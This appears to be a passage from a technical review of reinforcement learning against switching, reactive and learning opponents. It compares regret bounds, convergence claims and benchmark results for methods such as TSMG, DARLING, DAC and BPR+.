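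The learner also needs a fairly accurate model of every context to begin with. Without one, short sequences of steps must contain enough information to separate the contexts, and a known exploration policy must reach every state. In tests on random problems with seven contexts, 15 states and three actions, a learner that started from a good model did as well as one that was told the contexts afterwards, while a learner that started from a poor model settled on a worse policy. The method for finding a good first model used a million short episodes on a problem with three contexts, seven states and two actions, and it still failed when δ was below 0.2.

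### An opponent that switches during a long game

In a single long game, the cost of recognising a new context arises once per switch instead of once per episode. Regret can therefore grow slowly even against a benchmark that knows every policy of the opponent and every switch time. DiGiovanni and Tewari prove such a result for TSMG, the algorithm that combines Thompson sampling with a test for changes. If the opponent goes through ℓ phases in T steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected regret is at most of the order of

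ℓ + √(ℓT log(T log T))

The proof combines four facts:

1. While the opponent's policy is fixed and no false alarm occurs, TSMG is ordinary Thompson sampling in a single MDP. Its regret grows roughly as the square root of the length of the phase.
2. After a switch, the test usually raises the alarm within two epochs. The learner may play badly until then, but this loss does not grow with T. Over all phases it adds the term ℓ.
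3. In each phase, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/√(ℓT), and so is the chance of two missed comparisons in a row. Even if such an error cost the whole game, up to T points, all phases together would add only about 2√(ℓT).
4. The square roots from the separate phases add up to the most when all phases are equally long. The sum is then ℓ × √(T/ℓ), which equals √(ℓT).

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for six phases in 100,000 steps is √600,000, or about 775 points out of a possible 100,000. With 1,000 phases, it is 10,000 points. If the opponent switches at every step, the bound reaches the maximum of 100,000, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

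The assumptions rule out the fastest switching because each phase must be long enough to learn in, with at least one whole epoch between two switches. Epochs in the experiments last at least 2,500 steps, so 100,000 steps can contain at most about 40 phases. TSMG also relies on knowing the game and seeing the opponent's actions, and the theorem requires its family of policies to include everything the opponent might play. The game must also keep returning to one particular state, whichever best response the learner is using, because each epoch starts there. DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that this is a strong requirement when the state records past moves.

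The theorem also needs a suitable threshold for the change test. Even if all 16 states of the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment were equally common, the paper's formula would require a threshold above about 4.9, but the test's maximum is 2. To satisfy the formula, a single epoch would have to be longer than the entire game. The theorem therefore describes how regret grows in games far longer than those in the experiments. In the experiments, regret did grow roughly as the square root of time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a grid game, but its growth was closer to linear in Bach-or-Stravinsky.

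No algorithm can improve on √(ℓT) regret in the worst case, because each of the ℓ phases may be a completely new problem of length T/ℓ, with regret of at least about √(T/ℓ).

### Scheduled resets, MASTER and DARLING

An older approach does not test for changes. UCRL2, an algorithm for a single unknown MDP, can handle a changing environment if it discards its data on a fixed schedule. Its regret then grows as ℓ^(1/3) T^(2/3), or about 3,900 points for six phases in 100,000 steps, five times the figure for TSMG. The schedule wastes data because it has to allow for a change at any moment. In this example, it resets the algorithm about 153 times for five changes. The schedule must also be set using the number of phases, which has to be known beforehand. But the approach can cope with changes too small for any test to detect, and it does not require observing the opponent's actions.

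MASTER, which Wei and Luo proposed in 2021, seemed to offer the better rate without knowing the number of changes. It runs several copies of a learning algorithm on a random schedule and restarts when their results suggest that the environment has changed. DiGiovanni and Tewari treated its √(ℓT) rate as established. In *DARLING* (2026), Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli found an error in the proof. One step conditions on an event that changes the probabilities of the random schedule, but still uses the original probabilities. They know of no way to repair the proof, so MASTER's rate is currently unproved. They also calculate that MASTER would need more than 10^19 episodes before its test could signal a change. TSMG's proof does not rely on MASTER and is unaffected.

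Their method, DARLING, uses only the agent's states, actions and rewards, so it would work for a carrier that cannot see what the sweeper does. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm and restarts it when it detects a change. At regular intervals it inserts a probing episode in which the agent acts at random, and it uses the results only to test for changes in the rewards and transitions. Without these probes, a carrier that had settled on the long aisle would never notice that the sweeper had left the short one.

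With S states, A actions and N changes over T episodes of H steps, DARLING's regret is of order √(SAH³NT), ignoring logarithms. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, the first such lower bound for episodic MDPs that change abruptly. DARLING's guarantee requires that changes be far enough apart to detect and that the agent be able to reach the places where they occur.

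The formula also implies that the bound is useful only if the opponent keeps each policy for many more than S × A × H episodes. The total reward cannot exceed HT, and the bound reaches that level once there are T/(SAH) changes. With ten states, five actions and ten steps, that means well over 500 episodes per policy, whereas teammates that learn together often update their policies after every episode.

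| Method | Growth of regret | Six phases in 100,000 steps | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 with scheduled resets | ℓ^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 3,900 | The number of phases, known beforehand |
| TSMG | √(ℓT) | 775 | Known game, visible opponent actions, long phases, a recurring state |
| MASTER | √(ℓT), but the proof contains an error | 775, if the rate holds | A limit on how long it takes to travel between states, if the number of phases is unknown |
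| DARLING | √(NT), counted in episodes | Not comparable | Changes only between episodes, far apart and within reach |

All four methods discard what they have learned when they restart, so none of these rates reflects any benefit from remembering old contexts, which is the main advantage a contextual model could have over plain resets. Suppose an opponent alternates between two policies for 1,000 phases, and the agent needs three steps to recognise each return. The agent would lose about √(2 × 100,000), or 447 points, while learning the two policies and about 3,000 more while recognising them, compared with 10,000 for an agent that starts afresh each time. This calculation is rough, and none of the theorems above proves such an improvement. A learning teammate may also never return to an old policy.

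### Does DAC converge?

Li and colleagues make a much stronger claim for DAC, the method that learns a value for each context and ranks actions by the highest one. In an appendix, they state that its context-based value function converges to the optimal joint value function, the values the team would obtain if everyone acted optimally from the next step on. They argue, without stating or proving a theorem, that contexts make the updates stationary and that the usual Q-learning update then converges to the optimum.

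In the most favourable case, the context labels are always correct, there are few contexts, the agent uses a table instead of a neural network, and the rule for switching between contexts never changes. The state and context together then form the state of an ordinary MDP, and Q-learning converges to the agent's best response to its teammates' actual behaviour. That response may not be optimal for the team.

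A two-round version of the team game shows the difference. The partner plays action 1 in the first round, then action 1 or action 2 with equal probability in the second, and each action is a separate context. If the agent plays action 1 in the first round, it earns 8 points. DAC's learning target then adds the best value in the next context, which is 8 or 6 and averages 7, so the estimate settles at 8 + 7 = 15. The optimal joint value is 16, because an optimal team plays action 1 in both rounds.

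DAC takes the maximum over contexts only when it ranks actions, not when it computes the target. The estimate reaches 16 only if the partner already plays optimally in the second round, which is part of what must be proved. In this example the agent would still choose correctly, because matching on action 2 in the first round is worth at most 6 + 7 = 13. DAC can therefore perform well even though its values do not converge to the joint optimum.

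In practice, conditions are also less favourable when teammates learn, because the probabilities of the next context change and the target changes with them. Suppose the sweeper used to leave light mode one time in ten and now leaves it half the time. The carrier's value for the short aisle in light mode drops from 9.20 to about 8.95, although nothing within either mode has changed. Any proof like Regehr and Ayoub's would fail here, as before, because the records no longer share one expected value.

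The meaning of a context label can also change during training. DAC assigns a context to each stored transition using the current version of its encoder, which is still training. Label 3 may therefore refer to one context early on and a different one later, while the table entry or network output for label 3 carries over.

DAC also uses far too few context labels to represent joint actions, which the joint value function requires. On one StarCraft map with ten marines, it uses ten contexts, but nine teammates with only two actions each would already have 512 joint actions.

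Li and colleagues support the claim with the values DAC learned in the team game, which closely match the payoffs. But that game ends after one round, so its targets contain no next context and the game cannot test this part of the argument.

### What decentralised teams can guarantee

Jiang and Lu (2023) prove in *Best Possible Q-Learning* (BQL) that each agent's value for an action converges to the best value of any joint action that includes it. DAC has no convergence theorem of this kind. BQL takes the maximum over the other agents' policies inside the learning target, so the first-round value in the two-round game would be 8 + 8 = 16.

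The proof requires every estimate to start at the lowest possible return. Estimates can then rise but never exceed the true optimum, because no policy of the other agents can yield more. Each full update multiplies the largest remaining gap by at most γ. If the team game never ended and γ were 0.9, the estimates would start at −120 and the best joint value would be 80. The largest gap would be 200 points at first and at most about 1 point after 50 updates. This rate applies to the version that checks every possible policy of the others at each update. The version that checks one policy at a time needs less computation per update and also converges, but the proof doesn't establish a rate for it.

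The result also requires that there be only one optimal joint policy, or an agreed way to break ties, and that every agent see the full state. To sample all the local dynamics that BQL needs, the agents divide training into epochs and keep their policies fixed within each one, so each epoch's data comes from a single context. The agents know when contexts switch because they have agreed on the schedule. The neural-network version drops the epochs, so the theorem does not directly apply to it.

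Xu, Bi and Chang (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Player Q-Learning in Episodic Markov Decision Processes with Information Asymmetry*, go further and remove the hidden context altogether. Their players cannot see one another's actions, but they share all rewards and states and agree beforehand to run the same deterministic algorithm. Each player keeps a table of values for joint actions, picks the best joint action, using a fixed ordering to break ties, and plays its own part of it. The tables start out the same and receive the same updates, so they stay the same, and every player knows what the others are doing.

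The team's regret is therefore the same as that of a central Q-learner, on the order of √(H⁴SAT) up to logarithms, where A is the number of joint actions and T the total number of steps. A grows exponentially with the size of the team. Two players with three actions each have nine joint actions, while ten such players have 59,049, which makes the bound 81 times as large. The agreement also fails if even one teammate runs different software or explores at random.

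Noise that differs between players causes a similar problem. For players who each receive their own noisy copy of the reward, Xu and colleagues propose a period of joint exploration, after which each player commits to the joint action that looks best in its own table. They give a bound that grows as T^(2/3). But if the team game had only actions 2 and 3, with both matches worth 6 points on average, one player's noise might favour a match on action 2 and the other's a match on action 3. The players would then commit to different joint actions and earn 0 in every round after exploration. The fixed ordering would not help, because neither player would see a tie. The bound therefore seems to need a clear gap between the best joint action and the next best.

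## Opponents that react to the agent

Most guarantees for switching contexts assume that the opponent's changes are exogenous, meaning that they do not depend on what the agent does. This is the model's most important assumption because it lets the agent respond to the current context without considering how its action affects the next one.

### A switch that the agent causes

Take a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for 100 rounds, in which the agent earns these points:

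| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 |

The opponent is Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. Suppose the agent models it with a "cooperating" context and a "defecting" context, with transition probabilities X(c′ | c). These probabilities do not depend on the agent's action, so the expected value of the later rounds is the same whether the agent cooperates or defects now. Defecting earns 2 points more immediately in the cooperating context and 1 point more in the defecting one, so the agent always defects. It earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104, whereas an agent that always cooperated would have earned 300.

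More experience doesn't correct the mistake. After the first round the opponent always defects, as a long-lasting defecting context would predict. If the agent explores by cooperating at random in 5% of rounds, the opponent also cooperates in 5% of rounds. The model treats these rounds as rare, brief switches to the cooperating context and predicts their frequency correctly, but it doesn't capture that each switch follows the agent's own cooperation.

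Adding the agent's last action to the state repairs the model, because Tit-for-Tat is then a single fixed policy. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no fixed end to the game, the action values are:

| State | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent just cooperated | 30 | 29.3 |
| Agent just defected | 27 | 25.3 |

The agent now cooperates, and if it has been defecting, it accepts zero points for one round to restore cooperation. With a discount factor below 2/3, it would do better to defect. In a game of exactly 100 rounds, an agent that also counted the rounds would defect in the last one and earn 302 points.

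An agent using the context-based Q-table of Li and colleagues can find this solution without changing the state, because the learning target uses the context that actually came next. If the labels track the opponent's current move and the agent tries both actions often enough, it learns that defecting leads to the defecting context. An exogenous switching rule is a problem when the agent plans with it, or when, as in TSMG, the agent computes its best response as if the opponent's current policy would not change.

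### Opponents with longer memories

Modelling an opponent that defects only after the agent defects twice in a row requires a state that includes the agent's last two actions. In general, modelling an opponent that remembers the agent's last m actions requires 2^m states, which is over a million when m is 20.

*Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) studies contexts whose probabilities can depend on the whole history. If the probabilities depend only on the previous step, adding the context to the state produces an ordinary MDP, as it did for Tit-for-Tat. For longer histories, the paper's "logistic" model replaces the history with a short list of running totals. Each past step's contribution to the totals fades by a factor α per step, and the totals determine the probability of each context.

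Suppose an opponent's trust in the agent is one such total, with α = 0.9. Each cooperation adds 1 and each defection subtracts 1. After a long period of cooperation, the total is close to 10. One defection lowers it to 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and a second lowers it to 6.2. If the opponent cooperates with probability e^(0.3u) / (1 + e^(0.3u)) when the total is u, that probability falls from 95% to 92% and then 87%. The agent needs to track only one number, although actions from 20 rounds ago still have 12% of their original weight.

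For this model, Tennenholtz and colleagues prove a regret bound that grows with the square root of the number of episodes and does not grow exponentially with history length. They assume that the agent sees each context after acting. If each context is an opponent's move, an agent that can see those moves meets this condition, but a fully decentralised agent may not.

Their experiments use film recommendations instead of opponents. A simulated user's tastes shift over 300 steps in response to the films the system suggests. Their method earned more reward than the planning algorithm it builds on, and the gap widened as past events had a longer influence. A version of that algorithm that used the last 30 observations did better only at α = 0.1, where the past fades almost at once. The simulated user reacts to the system but, unlike a rival, isn't trying to influence it.

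### Opponents that learn

A learning opponent's response can depend on its entire past, so adding recent actions to the state captures only part of that past. But an agent that understands how its opponent learns can influence what the opponent learns.

In the game Bach or Stravinsky, for example, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. If both choose Bach, the agent earns 2 points and the partner earns 1. If both choose Stravinsky, these payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both earn nothing. The partner is a Q-learner with a step size of 0.1 that treats each round as a separate game. Its estimates are 2 for Stravinsky and 1 for Bach, so it plays Stravinsky.

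If the agent treats this context as fixed, it plays Stravinsky forever and earns 1 point a round. If it insists on Bach, both players earn nothing and the partner's estimate for Stravinsky falls by 10% each round. After seven rounds the estimate is 0.96, and the partner switches to Bach. The agent has given up 7 points and now earns 2 points a round instead of 1, so it breaks even after another seven rounds.

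Even an agent that predicted all of this perfectly might not insist. With a discount factor of 0.9, getting 1 point a round from Stravinsky forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 points, while getting nothing for seven rounds and then 2 points a round forever is worth 0.9^7 × 20, or about 9.6.

*Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces the discounted total with the average reward per step over an unlimited future, which gives temporary losses no weight. Its "active Markov game" also includes the other agents' policy update rules, so the agent's present actions affect the policies it will face later.

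Their method, FURTHER, uses a network that takes the other agents' actions and infers a hidden description of their current policies and how these change. The agent then learns a policy that maximises its average reward given that description. In Bach or Stravinsky, FURTHER consistently reached the agent's preferred outcome against a Q-learner that initially preferred the other one. LILI, which also models the partner's learning but discounts future rewards, often ended at the other outcome. It did worse than FURTHER at every discount factor Kim and colleagues tried, and its training became unstable as the factor approached 1. In a simulated sumo match between two robots, FURTHER won 60.6% of its bouts against LILI and 63.9% against a method that assumes opponents will not change.

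Insisting on Bach helps the agent only if the partner eventually gives in. If the partner never learned, the agent would get nothing in every round, and so would two agents that each insisted on their own preferred outcome. Kim and colleagues tested two FURTHER agents together in a game where both prefer the same outcome, so this conflict did not arise.

### Opponents that teach a false pattern

An opponent can also exploit how the agent learns. DiGiovanni and Tewari warn that an opponent can "teach" a slowly adapting agent mistaken beliefs about future behaviour. Adapting quickly does not remove the danger if the opponent can predict how the agent will adapt.

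Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors and always chooses the move that beats its opponent's most common move in the last five rounds. An opponent that knows this starts with rock five times, so the agent plays paper. The opponent then plays scissors and wins three rounds in a row, until scissors becomes the most common move in the window and the agent switches to rock. The opponent then plays paper for three rounds, rock for three, and so on. It wins every round after the first five, because its own past moves determine what the agent plays next.

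The contexts look clear to the agent, and it identifies each one within three rounds. Yet it loses every round, while an agent that chose its moves at random would break even on average. Learning can do better than random play against a less cunning opponent, such as one described in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) that plays rock for the first half of a long match and paper for the second half. An agent that learns can win most of the rounds, while random play still only breaks even.

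### Two kinds of regret

The usual measures of regret do not include what an agent loses by provoking its opponent. External regret is how much more the best fixed policy would have earned against the policies the opponent actually used. The benchmark in TSMG's √(ℓT) bound is stricter because it can change policy each time the opponent switches, but it is also evaluated against the opponent's actual sequence of policies. DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that this is weaker than a comparison that accounts for how a strategic opponent would have responded to better play. They chose it to avoid modelling why the opponent switches.

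Policy regret includes the opponent's response. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, describe the opponent by functions f_t, which give its policy in episode t as a response to all the learner's policies so far. If V(π, μ) is the learner's expected reward when it plays π and the opponent plays μ, the two kinds of regret over T episodes are:

- external regret: max over π of Σ [ V(π, f_t(π_1, …, π_t)) − V(π_t, f_t(π_1, …, π_t)) ]
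- policy regret: max over π of Σ [ V(π, f_t(π, …, π)) − V(π_t, f_t(π_1, …, π_t)) ]

They differ only in the first term. Policy regret asks what the opponent would have done if the learner had played π from the start. If each round against Tit-for-Tat counts as an episode and the learner either always cooperates or always defects, the results are:

| Agent | Points earned | External regret | Policy regret |
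|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |

External regret ranks the agents in the wrong order. The defector has zero regret because defecting was the best reply to an opponent that defected 99 times. The cooperator has a regret of 200 points because defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500. But Tit-for-Tat would not have kept cooperating with a defector.

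The result depends on what counts as an episode. If all 100 rounds form a single episode, Tit-for-Tat is a fixed policy that depends on the history, and both measures give the defector a regret of 196. External regret therefore accounts for an opponent's reactions within an episode but not those that carry over to later episodes.

### How hard these opponents are to learn against

Low regret can be out of reach even when the opponent doesn't react to the learner at all. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, study a learner that sees states and rewards but not the opponent's actions. They prove that for any algorithm there is a game in which its external regret over K episodes of H steps is at least of the order of

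min( √(2^H × K), K )

The game behind this bound has at most two states per step, two actions for the learner and four for the opponent. The learner must follow a secret code of H bits to earn a reward, which comes only at the end. At every step it lands in one of two states, one of which means that it is still on track. The opponent randomly chooses which one in each episode, so the learner cannot tell whether it is on track until the end. With H = 20 there are about a million possible codes, and regret grows in proportion to K until K is roughly that large.

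The lock with two guards in the previous section used one hidden context per episode, and a learner that saw the opponent's actions could have opened it easily. Liu and colleagues show that seeing the actions is not enough in general. In their construction, the opponent's action chooses the next state and reward, so the learner gains no information from seeing it beyond the state and reward. An opponent that draws one of H policies at random in each episode can then imitate a latent MDP, and regret is at least of order min(K, 2^H) / H. An opponent with a single fixed policy that depends on the history, like Tit-for-Tat but with a longer and more complicated memory, can imitate any POMDP, and the lower bound on regret is then of order min(K, 2^H).

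Learning becomes feasible if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm for this setting whose external regret grows with the square root of K, whatever policies the opponent uses, when the benchmark policies depend only on the state and step. The algorithm may still take too long to run in practice. They also prove that, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false, no efficient algorithm can achieve low regret in general, even if the learner knows the game and the opponent's short list of policies.

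Nguyen-Tang and Arora point out that this remedy does not work for policy regret. A revealed policy shows how the opponent responded to what the learner did, but not how it would have responded to something else.

They also prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. The proof uses an opponent that remembers the learner's policy from the first episode. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, one opponent might cooperate forever if the learner's first move was to cooperate and defect forever otherwise, while another does the reverse. Whatever the learner plays first, one of these opponents will defect for the rest of the game, and the learner cannot know beforehand which one it faces.

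Limiting the opponent's memory and fixing its response rule do not solve the problem either, because the opponent may still respond arbitrarily to each of the learner's policies. For instance, it may be generous to exactly one of them. With two actions, five states and four steps per episode, there are 2^20 (about a million) deterministic policies, and the learner may have to try most of them.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore add a condition they call consistency. If two of the learner's policies agree in a given state at a given step, the opponent must behave the same way there against both. In the example, the learner then has only 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 responses to learn, and policy regret can grow as slowly as the square root of the number of episodes. If the opponent remembers several episodes, the learner must also change policy rarely. Their algorithm repeats each new policy for a few episodes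 before collecting data, so that the opponent is no longer reacting to the previous policy.

Tit-for-Tat is consistent, but many sensible opponents are not. A sweeper would violate the condition if it moved to the loading dock because the carrier had started using the short aisle, since its behaviour at the dock would then depend on the carrier's choice at the shelf. The learner must also see the opponent's actions, and the algorithms search through every policy the learner could play, which is feasible only for very small problems.

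### When every agent models the others

If the opponent also models the agent, each side's policy depends on its beliefs about the other, so those beliefs are part of the hidden context the other faces. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes the resulting infinite regress, in which each side has to model what the other will do, what the other expects it to do, and so on.

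Accurate inference by both agents can make things worse. In the team game with only actions 2 and 3, the agents earn 6 for a match and 0 otherwise. If one starts with 2 and the other with 3, each correctly identifies the other's last action, wrongly predicts that the other will repeat it, and plays the best response. They therefore swap actions every round and never match. They could escape this cycle by reacting less reliably to each other. If each kept its old action half the time, there would be an even chance in each round that exactly one of them switched, after which they would match and stay matched.

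Some methods avoid the endless regress by assuming that the opponent follows a particular learning rule and calculating how the agent's actions will change the opponent's next update. Weis and colleagues observe that this becomes inconsistent when the opponent does the same, because neither is then the simple learner that the other assumes.

Another approach is to let the agents read each other's code. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs, a program can cooperate exactly when it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs do cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Proofs about arbitrary programs are impossible in general, so *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* uses a language model to read the opponent's code and write a response, and the agents take turns revising their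 programs. The method solved several small coordination games and a grid task in which agents gather food together. Reading the opponent's code removes the hidden context, but companies that do not share data about their robots' actions are unlikely to share the robots' code.

### Cooperation from mutual pressure

Weis and colleagues found that agents which infer their opponents' behaviour can learn to cooperate without an explicit model of how those opponents learn. They used a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which players score 1 point each for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector scores 2 points and the cooperator loses 1.

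Each learning agent, one of the sequence models described earlier, played half its games against another learner and half against an opponent with fixed, randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents did not know which opponent they faced. With this mixture, agents trained by either of two algorithms learned to cooperate with each other.

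Two variations show which parts of the set-up mattered. The agents ended up defecting when they trained only against other learners, and also when Weis and colleagues told them what kind of opponent they faced and, for the simple opponents, its exact policy. The second result is awkward for a contextual model, because agents that knew the context from the start did worse with each other than those that had to infer it.

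Weis and colleagues explain this with further experiments. They trained an agent only against varied simple opponents, which led it to adapt to each opponent during the game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, meaning it rewarded cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile but defected often enough to take the larger share. For example, if one player always cooperates and the other defects in a quarter of the rounds, the defector earns 1.25 points a round and the cooperator earns 0.5, which is still more than the zero each would get from mutual defection.

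Finally, they trained two extortionists against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and training then reinforced that cooperation. The adaptability that lets a rival exploit an agent can therefore lead to cooperation when both agents have it. An agent that knows its opponent from the start has less need to adapt during the game, so its opponent has less chance to shape its behaviour.

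The final step was less reliable with A2C, the standard algorithm. The two extortionists at first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they later went back to defecting. The study also covers only one two-player game with small networks, and the agents saw each other's moves in every round, which fully decentralised agents do not.

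## Testing whether context inference works, and the results so far

An agent can earn a high average reward without inferring anything about the agents around it. One policy may happen to suit all of them, or its teammates may have adapted to it. To find out whether context inference works, an experimenter has to change an opponent's policy without telling the agent when, and compare the agent with others that have more or less information.

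### Planted switches and reference agents

Three reference agents help to interpret the result. The first receives the true context at every step and plays the best response to it. The second runs the same learning algorithm without contexts. The third also lacks contexts but discards what it has learned on a fixed schedule. Comparison with the third agent shows whether detecting switches is better than forgetting at regular intervals.

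Suppose the partner in the team game cycles through types A, B and C, changing every 100 rounds. The informed agent earns 4 points a round with A and 3.6 with B or C, or about 3.7 on average. An agent that plays one action for the whole game averages at most −2. An agent that infers contexts and averages 2.3 therefore closes about three quarters of the gap between those two averages.

Different faults can produce that score. An agent with only two contexts might merge types B and C and play action 2 against both. It would then score 4 against A, 3.6 against B and −0.6 against C, an average of 2.3. An agent that distinguishes all three types but notices each switch 14 rounds late would also average 2.3. The score in each round after a switch shows which fault an agent has. The first agent does badly throughout every C phase, while the second does badly for 14 rounds after each switch and then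 plays perfectly.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the informed agent late in each phase | A lasting shortfall against some opponents | Too few contexts |
| Count the steps from a switch until the score matches the informed agent's | A long recovery | Late detection |
| Keep the opponent fixed, and count resets or changes of label | Frequent resets or changes | False alarms |
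| Replace the inferred context with one from another episode | No change in the score | Unused contexts |
| Predict the others' next actions with and without the context | No gain in accuracy | Contexts that track something other than behaviour |
| Compare with scheduled resets | No advantage | Detection that does no better than regular forgetting |
| Bring in opponents that were absent from training | A score no better than without contexts | Contexts that fit only familiar opponents |

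Long phases can make a slow detector look almost perfect. If the opponent changed policy every 1,000 rounds, a 14-round delay would lower the agent's average score by only 0.14 points a round. The opponent should also return to some of its old policies, because otherwise an agent that remembers contexts has no advantage over one that starts afresh.

The prediction check can expose labels like those DAC learned in the team game, which seem to stand for "matched", "clashed" and "missed". Such a label can change whenever the agent changes its own action, so it predicts the partner's next action poorly.

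The informed agent's score is the highest achievable only when the opponents don't react to that agent. In experiments by Weis and colleagues, agents that knew their opponent's type from the start did worse when playing each other than agents that had to infer it.

### Tests with planted switches

An early example that included an informed agent comes from Hernandez-Leal, Rosman and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*. Their agent, BPR+, keeps a library of opponent strategies with a best response to each, and adds a new strategy when its rewards become unlikely under all the known ones. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent switched at random among Tit-for-Tat, Pavlov and Bully every 200 rounds. These are the average rewards per round over 100 trials:

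| Agent | Knew the possible strategies | Started with no information |
|---|---|---|
| Informed of the current strategy | 2.53 | 2.32 |
| BPR+ | 2.24 | 2.17 |
| MDP-CL, which also models the opponent as an MDP | 2.18 | 2.11 |
| WOLF-PHC, which adjusts its learning speed and has no opponent models | 1.71 | 1.77 |

BPR+ earned 89% of the informed agent's reward in the first experiment and 94% in the second. Its own score fell between the two, although prior knowledge should have helped. The two experiments probably contained different mixtures of strategies, and the only evidence of this is that the informed agent's score also fell. BPR+ beat MDP-CL by only 0.06 points, with standard deviations of about 0.3 across trials, although Hernandez-Leal and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant.

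Recovery time depended on whether BPR+ already had the opponent's strategy in its library. Against Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov, it reached the best possible reward after about four rounds. When Bully, which was not in the library, appeared at round 100, BPR+ had to explore and build a new model, which took until about round 160, or roughly 30% of a 200-round phase. The method assumes that the opponent does not switch again while BPR+ is learning.

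The same paper describes how an agent can miss a switch because its reward doesn't change. If the opponent changes from Tit-for-Tat to always cooperating, an agent that has been cooperating still earns 3 points a round, although it could now earn 5 by defecting. Timing the recovery from a drop in reward would not reveal this loss, but the comparison with an informed agent would. BPR+ keeps exploring throughout the game so that it can detect such switches.

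DiGiovanni and Tewari tested TSMG, which combines Thompson sampling with a change test, in games of 100,000 steps where the opponent went through six phases. In the first two experiments, the opponent put 85% of its weight on one of four base strategies and 5% on each of the others, and moved to the next strategy at each switch. They drew ten schedules of switch times at random, played 30 games on each, and measured regret against an informed agent. They reported the regret on the worst schedule at every point in time.

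The other reference agents were Thompson sampling without any change test and the same algorithm with scheduled resets. The results varied by game:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** TSMG's regret ended far below that of both reference agents.
- **Grid world:** Two players race to a shared goal and lose points if they collide. TSMG had less than half the total regret of either reference agent.
- **Bach-or-Stravinsky:** TSMG still did better than both, but its regret grew almost in proportion to time.
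- **A three-action mixture of the two matrix games:** The opponent proposed an outcome and punished departures from it, in six different styles. TSMG had the lowest regret of the three, but the shapes of the curves were hard to tell apart.

A variant of TSMG that compares estimates of the opponent's parameters did better still in Bach-or-Stravinsky, and slightly better in the mixture.

The agent with scheduled resets was probably weaker than it needed to be. According to the paper's formula, its first resets came only a few steps apart. The gaps grew to about 165 steps by step 2,500 and never exceeded 1,940. Because the algorithm keeps each policy for at least 2,500 steps, the agent chose every policy using less than one epoch of data, and sometimes almost none. A schedule with fewer resets would have been a harder test for TSMG.

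In every game except the mixture, the opponent's first two strategies came back in phases five and six, so an agent that had stored them could have reused them. None of the algorithms compared did this, so the experiments give no evidence about the value of remembering contexts.

DiGiovanni and Tewari also tried a second grid world but dropped it because the learner earned the best possible reward even with badly wrong estimates of its opponent. An environment can test context inference only if inferring the wrong context leads the learner to choose an action that earns less reward.

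### DAC among teammates that learn

The evidence for DAC, which learns context labels from an agent's own transitions, comes from teams whose members all learn at once. Li and colleagues compared it with independent Q-learning, hysteretic Q-learning and I2Q, using five random seeds for each method.

In their predator-prey task, two predators chase one moving prey on a 5 by 5 grid for 100 steps. The team earns 1 point when the predators catch the prey together, and the prey then reappears elsewhere. If only one predator attacks, the team loses P points. P controls how strong relative overgeneralisation is.

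A simplified version shows why. Suppose each predator only decides whether to attack, and the partner attacks with probability p. Attacking gives an average reward of p − (1 − p)P. Holding back gives −pP, because the team still incurs the penalty P when the partner attacks alone. Attacking is therefore better only if p is more than P / (1 + 2P), a threshold that rises with the penalty, from 19% for a penalty of 0.3 to 25% for 0.5 and 33% for 1.0.

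| Penalty P | Independent Q-learning | Hysteretic Q-learning | I2Q | DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learns | Learns | Learns | Learns |
| 0.3 | Fails | Learns, with a lower final score | Does poorly | Learns |
| 0.5 | Fails | Learns, with a lower final score | Does poorly | Learns |
| 1.0 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Learns |

The second set of tests used seven maps from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one soldier in a battle against the game's built-in AI, and the score is the share of battles won. DAC led on five maps. Three of these pit a squad of marines against a squad with one more, and the other two pit three stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against four or five zealots, which fight at close range. On an easier map, DAC roughly tied with independent Q-learning. On 3s5z, where three stalkers and five zealots fight an identical army, no method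 learned to play well. Li and colleagues suspect that DAC's exploration did not cover enough of the situations that its values depend on.

StarCraft agents see only part of the battlefield, so a context label that improves the prediction of rewards might represent either the teammates' policy or an enemy that the agent cannot see.

Li and colleagues also varied DAC's settings in predator-prey, and two of the results match faults in the list of checks. With five contexts, DAC did poorly at a penalty of 0.5, which suggests too few contexts. With 20 contexts, it did worse at a penalty of 1.0, probably because each context then had less data. Removing the KL term, which encourages the encoder to use all its labels, lowered performance, which is consistent with some contexts going unused. Raising the term's weight from the standard 0.001 to 0.01 or 0.1 also lowered performance.

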